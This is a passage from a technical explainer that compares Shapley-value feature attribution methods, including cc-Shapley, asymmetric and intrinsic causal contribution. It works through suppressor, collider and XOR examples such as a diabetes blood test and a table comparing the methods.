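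The critics have made this argument about many methods besides Shapley values. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the target, and argues that a feature should be called important only if it has such a relation. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that users can misunderstand the model because explanation methods don't tell them whether a feature is a suppressor or a confounder. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that credit suppressors "suppressor attributors" and counts Shapley values and SHAP among them. Martin and Haufe qualify this slightly by noting that one approximation of Shapley values gave the suppressor no credit in the 2023 paper's example, but they say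 this holds only for that example and approximation.

Haufe co-wrote all of these papers, including the one with the signal and the disturbance, so they are closer to one sustained argument than to independent confirmation. The mathematics is correct and easy to check. The claim about users is plausible but has less support, because Martin and Haufe offer no user study. They show only that a reader who takes the attributions as evidence about diabetes would draw the wrong conclusions.

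The precondition proposed in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* is also open to dispute. In the earlier example, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, neither feature is associated with the outcome on its own, as Raskutti and colleagues note, yet the two together determine it. Under a rule that requires every important feature to be associated with the target by itself, both would count as unimportant. Martin and Haufe also consider it insufficient to score each feature alone, because features can provide information together that none provides separately. Such a rule doesn't distinguish these features from breakfast, which also becomes informative only in combination with another feature. The causal graph does distinguish them, because the binary features affect the outcome, while breakfast is connected to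 diabetes only through a collider.

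## Methods that give informative effects credit, and what they cost

Martin and Haufe use this difference between the graphs to build a measure of their own, cc-Shapley values, where "cc" stands for causal context. These values explain the real outcome $Y$. To score a feature $X_j$, the analyst observes that feature but sets the other features in the coalition $S$. The contribution of $X_j$ is then

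$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=E[Y\mid x_j,\,do(x_S)]-E[Y\mid do(x_S)],$$

and the cc-Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all coalitions, with the usual Shapley weights. For conditional values, the analyst would observe $X_j$ and $S$ alike. For do-Shapley values, the analyst would set them all.

### Zero for breakfast, credit for glucose

Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a cc-Shapley value of zero if the graph separates it from $Y$, meaning that every path between them contains a collider that blocks it. Setting the features in $S$ creates no new paths and, as with do-Shapley values, can't open a blocked one. So after the intervention, $x_j$ carries no information about $Y$, and the two expectations in the formula are equal for every $S$.

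In the blood test, the only path from breakfast to diabetes runs through the glucose reading, which is a collider, so breakfast gets zero. Glucose is different. The analyst observes it when scoring it, which leaves the arrow from diabetes to glucose in place. For the patient with a breakfast of 100 and a reading of 135, the contributions are:

| Feature scored | Nothing else known | Other feature set | cc-Shapley value |
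|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 | 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 | 0 |
| Glucose | 0.37 − 0.15 = 0.22 | 0.003 − 0.15 = −0.15 | 0.04 |

The analyst can compute all of this from ordinary records. Nothing causes breakfast, so setting it is the same as observing it. Glucose affects neither of the other variables, so setting it leaves them unchanged.

The two values add up to 0.04, while the prediction for this patient is 0.15 below average. Martin and Haufe write that the information in the breakfast now counts towards glucose, and the last column of contributions does depend on how much the patient ate. But 0.04 is also the conditional Shapley value of glucose, so the −0.18 that conditional values gave to breakfast has disappeared rather than moved to glucose, which accounts for the whole shortfall. The 0.04 is also misleading because it averages 0.22 and −0.15. A doctor who sees "breakfast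 0, glucose +0.04" would think the risk slightly raised, when the patient almost certainly doesn't have diabetes.

The zero for breakfast also depends on explaining $Y$ rather than the model's output. Martin and Haufe mention that one could explain the output instead, by adding it to the graph with an arrow from every feature the model uses. Breakfast then has a direct effect on that output, and its attribution returns to −0.28, its causal Shapley value. So cc-Shapley values can't repair an explanation of $f(X)$ and instead replace it with an account of the information the features carry about the disease.

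### Three tests

In their largest experiment, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and a target, and drew 30,000 cases from each. They regressed the target on one feature alone, then with a second feature observed, then with the second feature set. They also estimated how much the second feature acted as a collider on the paths between the first feature and the target. When it was almost purely a collider, observing it usually moved the first feature's coefficient far from its value in the one-feature regression, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged.

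Martin and Haufe estimated the graphs from the data instead of using the true ones. They used DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm for linear systems whose noise is not normally distributed. The simulated systems met those assumptions and had no hidden variables, so the conditions were about as favourable as possible. Each comparison also involved only one other feature, so it tested the component $I_{do(S)}(X_j)$ rather than a complete cc-Shapley value.

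The second test uses the simulated patients for whom conditional values made a high body mass index look protective. The two blood measurements, glucose and average blood sugar, affect neither diabetes nor the index, so setting them makes no difference, and the index has the same contribution in every coalition. For an index of 35, that contribution is +0.14, the same as the do-Shapley value. Unlike do-Shapley values, this method also gives the blood measurements credit. High glucose raises the estimated risk by an amount that depends on the patient's index, because a heavier patient has higher glucose anyway.

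The third test uses real measurements of proteins in cells, published by Sachs and colleagues in 2005, and a graph of how eight of the proteins affect one another. The task is to predict the level of one of them, PKA, on a scale of 0, 1 and 2. Martin and Haufe fitted a classifier for each protein from its direct causes and used these classifiers as a causal model. For the protein Jnk, conditional and cc-Shapley values both looked much like the association between Jnk and PKA alone. PKC had a slightly positive association with PKA, and its cc-Shapley values were also positive, but its conditional values were mixed or negative. For P38, conditional values were negative for many cells with a high level of the protein, while cc-Shapley values stayed closer to the association between P38 and PKA alone.

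This is a limited test of how the methods perform on real data. Martin and Haufe computed both kinds of value on cases drawn from the fitted causal model, so the graph was correct for those cases by construction. Nobody knows the right attributions for these proteins either. The test instead measures agreement with each protein's association on its own, which Martin and Haufe consider an incomplete measure.

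### What cc-Shapley values give up

A Shapley value uses one number $v(S)$ for each coalition, whatever order its features enter in. Here the coalition of breakfast and glucose has two expected outcomes, $E[Y\mid g,do(c)]=0.003$ if glucose enters last and $E[Y\mid c,do(g)]=0.15$ if breakfast does. Without a single value function, the jumps no longer telescope, so the values don't add up to the prediction gap. Symmetry also fails, and Shapley's theorem doesn't justify the weights. Martin and Haufe accept this deliberately, because effects of $Y$ would get no credit if the scored feature were set, and suppressors would get credit again if the other features were observed.

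The scored feature also keeps any association with $Y$ that comes from a common cause. In the rural district with storks, do-Shapley values credited 2 extra births to being rural and none to the storks. The cc-Shapley values credit 2 to being rural and 0.6 to the storks. Storks are informative about births, so a forecaster may be content with these values, but the politician who wants more births should not use them.

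Computing them takes a lot of computation. The basic algorithm takes a causal model, replaces the equations of the features in $S$ with random draws from their usual joint distribution, generates new data, and fits two prediction models to the data, one with $X_j$ and one without. Martin and Haufe do this for each feature and each coalition, which means fitting up to 896 models for the seven proteins used as features and would mean fitting more than 32 billion for 30 features. They suggest that existing approximations for Shapley values might help but didn't try any. Most of those approximations assume a single value function, so they would need adapting.

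Martin and Haufe also assume that the causal graph is known and that no hidden variable affects two of the variables in it. They say this is typically an oversimplification. They also restrict the method to data in which each column always means the same thing. The same pixel can show different things in different photographs, so the method can't explain image classifiers without further work.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

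Asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders that put causes first, do better on the patient with the large breakfast. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, kept efficiency, linearity and the null-player property but dropped symmetry. They argue that when one feature determines another, a user may want to credit the cause rather than split the credit equally. Their formula gives each order $\pi$ of the features a weight $w(\pi)$, with weights that add up to 1:

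$$\phi_i=\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i)-v(\text{features before } i)\bigr].$$

Weighting all feature orders equally gives the ordinary Shapley value. Orders that put causes first give more credit to root causes, and orders that put effects first give more to immediate causes. The method uses the conditional value function, so it requires no interventions, and it needs only a partial causal order.

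In the blood test, breakfast affects glucose, so only the order with breakfast first counts. Adding breakfast leaves the probability at 0.15, and then adding glucose lowers it to 0.003. The attributions are therefore 0 for breakfast, the suppressor, and −0.15 for glucose. They add up to the prediction gap, and glucose's attribution has the right sign. Frye and colleagues defined their values for a model's output, while Martin and Haufe's version uses $Y$, but the two are the same for the best possible model.

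The zero for breakfast follows from a general rule. If the analyst knows the full causal order and there are no hidden causes, all of a feature's direct causes enter before it. Given those causes, the feature is independent of everything except its own effects, so adding it changes nothing if the graph separates it from $Y$.

This guarantee no longer holds when there are hidden causes. In the earlier example of a signal $s=1$ and a disturbance $d=4$, suppose a hidden source causes the disturbance in both $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, and that signal and disturbance are normal with equal variance. Neither feature causes the other, so the asymmetric values average over both feature orders. For $s$, they therefore equal the conditional values, 1.75 for $x_1$ and −0.75 for $x_2$. The cc-Shapley values are 2.5 and 0. They remove the credit for the suppressor $x_2$, but their total of 2.5 is far from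 the true signal of 1.

Frye and colleagues applied a rough order to the features of a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, which leaves one in 495 of all possible orders. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small symmetric value but the largest asymmetric one, worth roughly 3 percent of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and because the asymmetric calculation adds it before them, it gets the credit for the information it shares with them. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) recommends asymmetric values for a similar purpose, measuring the importance of large sets of gene measurements.

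### A cause and an effect at the same distance

Martin and Haufe object that asymmetric values treat causes and effects inconsistently. In the causal chain $X\rightarrow M\rightarrow Y$, $X$ enters first and gets credit for all the information it carries about $Y$. In the anti-causal chain $Y\rightarrow M\rightarrow X$, $X$ enters after $M$, adds no further information about $Y$, and gets zero credit. For example, if a disease raises a blood marker and the marker causes a fever, the fever gets no credit, however well it predicts the disease.

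In this example, all three variables are equal. They are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we consider a case where they are 1. Each pair lists the value of $X$ and then of $M$.

| Kind of value | X → M → Y | Y → M → X |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Do-Shapley | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |
| cc-Shapley | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/2) |

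The cc-Shapley value of $X$ is the same in both directions, as Martin and Haufe say. They don't discuss $M$, whose value doubles from 1/4 in the causal chain to 1/2 in the anti-causal one. This happens because $M$ adds nothing once $X$ is set in the causal chain, but still adds something in the anti-causal chain. The anti-causal values then add up to 3/4, although the gap to be explained is 1/2, and $M$ gets twice as much as $X$ even though their data columns are identical. The objection therefore applies to cc-Shapley values too, but for $M$ instead of $X$.

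Whether a zero for the fever is a defect depends on what the user wants. The zero is right for a doctor who already has the blood marker result, because the fever adds nothing to it, but wrong for a doctor who hasn't ordered the test yet.

### The jump at a link of zero strength

Asymmetric values are also sensitive to a wrong causal order, as the example with XOR, the function that is 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, has already shown. Heskes and colleagues examined this further by letting the features agree with probability $(1+\epsilon)/2$, so that $\epsilon$ measures how strongly $X_1$ affects $X_2$. For the case in which both are 0, the theoretical values are:

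| Kind of value | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ε/4 − 1/4 | ε/4 − 1/4 |
| Causal | −1/4 | ε/2 − 1/4 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | ε/2 − 1/2 |

As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the conditional and causal values all approach −1/4, the same value they take when there is no arrow. The asymmetric values approach 0 and −1/2, but both jump to −1/4 when the arrow is deleted, even though the arrow has no effect in the limit. Heskes and colleagues saw the same jump in neural networks trained on 100 cases at a time, with 100 repetitions for each strength.

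The jump occurs because the weights depend on whether an arrow exists, not on how strong it is. An analyst who is unsure whether a weak effect exists can therefore get very different attributions depending on whether they include the arrow. XOR is an extreme case, though. If the features are independent and the model adds up their effects, the order makes no difference and the attributions don't jump. XOR is also a counterexample to the claim in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that symmetric and asymmetric versions of marginal values are identical because marginal values treat the features as independent. The claim is right for models that add up their features.

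Sun and colleagues raise a related objection that in any order that puts causes first, a cause can never get credit for its interactions with its effects, because the effects always enter later. If the output is the XOR of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $X_1$ causes $X_2$, then $X_1$ gets no credit even though the output depends on it as much as on $X_2$.

### Intrinsic causal contribution

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, also want to credit causes properly, but in another sense. In their example, train A runs late and delays train B, which then delays train C. They ask how much B contributes to C's delay beyond what it inherited from A.

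To measure this, they write the target as a function of all the noise terms in the causal model. If delays add up, C's delay is $N_A+N_B+N_C$, where each $N$ is the delay that one train adds itself. They then calculate how much learning each noise term reduces uncertainty about the target, measured as variance or entropy, and use the Shapley formula to average over all orders of learning the terms. If the trains' own delays have variances of 9, 4 and 1, those are also their contributions to C's total variance of 14. If B only passes on A's delay, it contributes nothing, whereas causal Shapley values would split the credit between A and B, as they did in the chain of ten copied features.

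Although the calculation uses noise, Janzing and colleagues interpret it as an intervention on the train itself. Their intervention lets B wait for A as usual and redraws only the delay that B adds, whereas an ordinary intervention would fix B's arrival time regardless of A.

When the target causes the features, this measure gives the features zero for the same reason that do-Shapley values do. In the blood test, nothing in the model causes diabetes, so $Y$ consists entirely of its own noise. Knowing the noise in breakfast or glucose therefore doesn't help predict $Y$, and the measure assigns the whole variance of $0.15\cdot0.85=0.1275$ to diabetes itself.

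Computing intrinsic contributions also requires more knowledge than a graph provides. Janzing and colleagues give the example of an encrypted bit, computed as the XOR of a message bit and a random key bit. The message contributes half a bit of entropy to the encrypted bit. But the message and the encrypted bit are statistically independent, so data on those two alone would look the same if the encrypted bit were pure noise, in which case the message would contribute nothing. Janzing and colleagues defend crediting the message, since it plainly did contribute to its own encryption. Sun and colleagues count the example as a reason not to use the measure when an analyst has only a graph and data. The contributions also depend on which variables are included, so if nobody records train A, its 9 goes to B.

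### Scoring one feature at a time

The simplest way to avoid colliders is never to look at two features together. The score is then

$$E[Y\mid x_j]-E[Y],$$

which is the first term of the cc-Shapley value. It needs no graph and only one fitted model per feature, and it is zero for any feature that is independent of $Y$. PatternLocal, the remedy proposed in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, begins with a linear approximation of the model around the case to be explained. Martin and Haufe describe this remedy and two earlier ones as, in essence, refitting each feature to the target by itself.

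For the patient with the large breakfast, the scores are 0 and 0.22. The glucose score matches what a doctor would think on seeing the reading alone. It is badly wrong about this patient because it leaves out the breakfast that explains the reading.

The other problem is that the scores can miss interactions. If $Y$ is the XOR of two fair coins, both coins score zero, although together they determine $Y$. Martin and Haufe's example, the product of two variables that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, doesn't show this, because learning that $X_1=1$ raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2, so the score is not zero. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if features are independent, a feature that is irrelevant once the others are known is also irrelevant alone. The reverse can fail, as it does with XOR.

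With XOR, cc-Shapley values work as intended. Each coin has an arrow to $Y$, so the graph doesn't separate either coin from $Y$, and each gets 1/4 when $Y=1$. Someone who wants to recover a message bit $Y$ from the key and the encrypted bit would have records that look exactly like those for the two coins, with three fair bits, any two of which determine the third. But here the message and the key both have arrows to the encrypted bit, so the graph separates the key from the message. When $Y=1$, the key gets a cc-Shapley value of 0 and the encrypted bit gets 1/4.

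A cc-Shapley value of zero means that a feature is unconnected to the target by itself. It does not show whether a model needs the feature. A developer who drops breakfast from the diabetes model because its value is zero would be misled, as would a spy who already has the encrypted text and ignores the key because its value is zero. To measure whether a model needs a feature, Raskutti and colleagues point to leave-one-covariate-out importance, which is how much the best achievable prediction gets worse without the feature and would be positive for both breakfast and the key.

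### Other proposals from 2026

Martin and Haufe presented cc-Shapley values at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and there seems to be no direct reply yet. Some rival proposals from the same year instead tie attributions more closely to action. *CAS* (2026) starts from a list of things that someone could change, each with a baseline and a target level. It computes Shapley values for the effect of these changes on $Y$ and reports each as a share of the total size of all the effects. This share is undefined when all the effects are zero, and the paper leaves out such cases, which would include every patient in the blood test.

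The edge-based method of Sun and colleagues explains a model's output using a graph that contains only the features and that output. It can show how breakfast affects the prediction, directly or through glucose, but it cannot take into account that breakfast is unrelated to diabetes.

Roos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, try to ease the requirement for a graph by learning from the data which graphs are possible and computing causal Shapley values for all of them. In most of their settings, the results were on average closer to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional values were, even when the learned set of graphs was wrong.

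How much learning the graph from data could help with cc-Shapley values depends on the graph. In the blood test example, records show that breakfast and diabetes are unrelated overall but related among patients with the same glucose reading. If there are no hidden variables and no effects that cancel exactly, the only graph that fits is one in which both affect glucose, so the records could justify giving breakfast a value of zero. Records cannot distinguish $X\rightarrow M\rightarrow Y$ from $Y\rightarrow M\rightarrow X$, so the analyst would have to report both sets of values or know the direction of the arrows from another source. In the encrypted message example, every pair of variables is independent, and the usual methods for learning a graph fail.

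### The methods compared

The table uses the patient with a breakfast of 100 and a reading of 135, whose predicted probability is 0.15 below average. "Separated" features are those with no open path to $Y$. Marginal and causal values explain the best possible model, and the methods in the other rows explain $Y$. Intrinsic contributions are shares of the variance across all patients. The causal knowledge listed for asymmetric and causal values follows *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of the same name.

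| Method | Breakfast, glucose | Adds up to −0.15 | Zero for separated features | Credit for effects of Y | Credit in XOR | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.18, 0.04 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Marginal | −0.32, 0.17 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Causal | −0.28, 0.13 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partial order, and which blocks have a hidden common cause |
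| Do-Shapley | 0, 0 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Graph |
| cc-Shapley | 0, 0.04 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Graph |
| Asymmetric conditional | 0, −0.15 | Yes | Only with a full order and no hidden causes | Not if they act through another feature | Only for the later feature | Partial order |
| Intrinsic contribution | 0, 0 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Structural equations |
| One feature at a time | 0, 0.22 | No | Yes | Yes | No | None |
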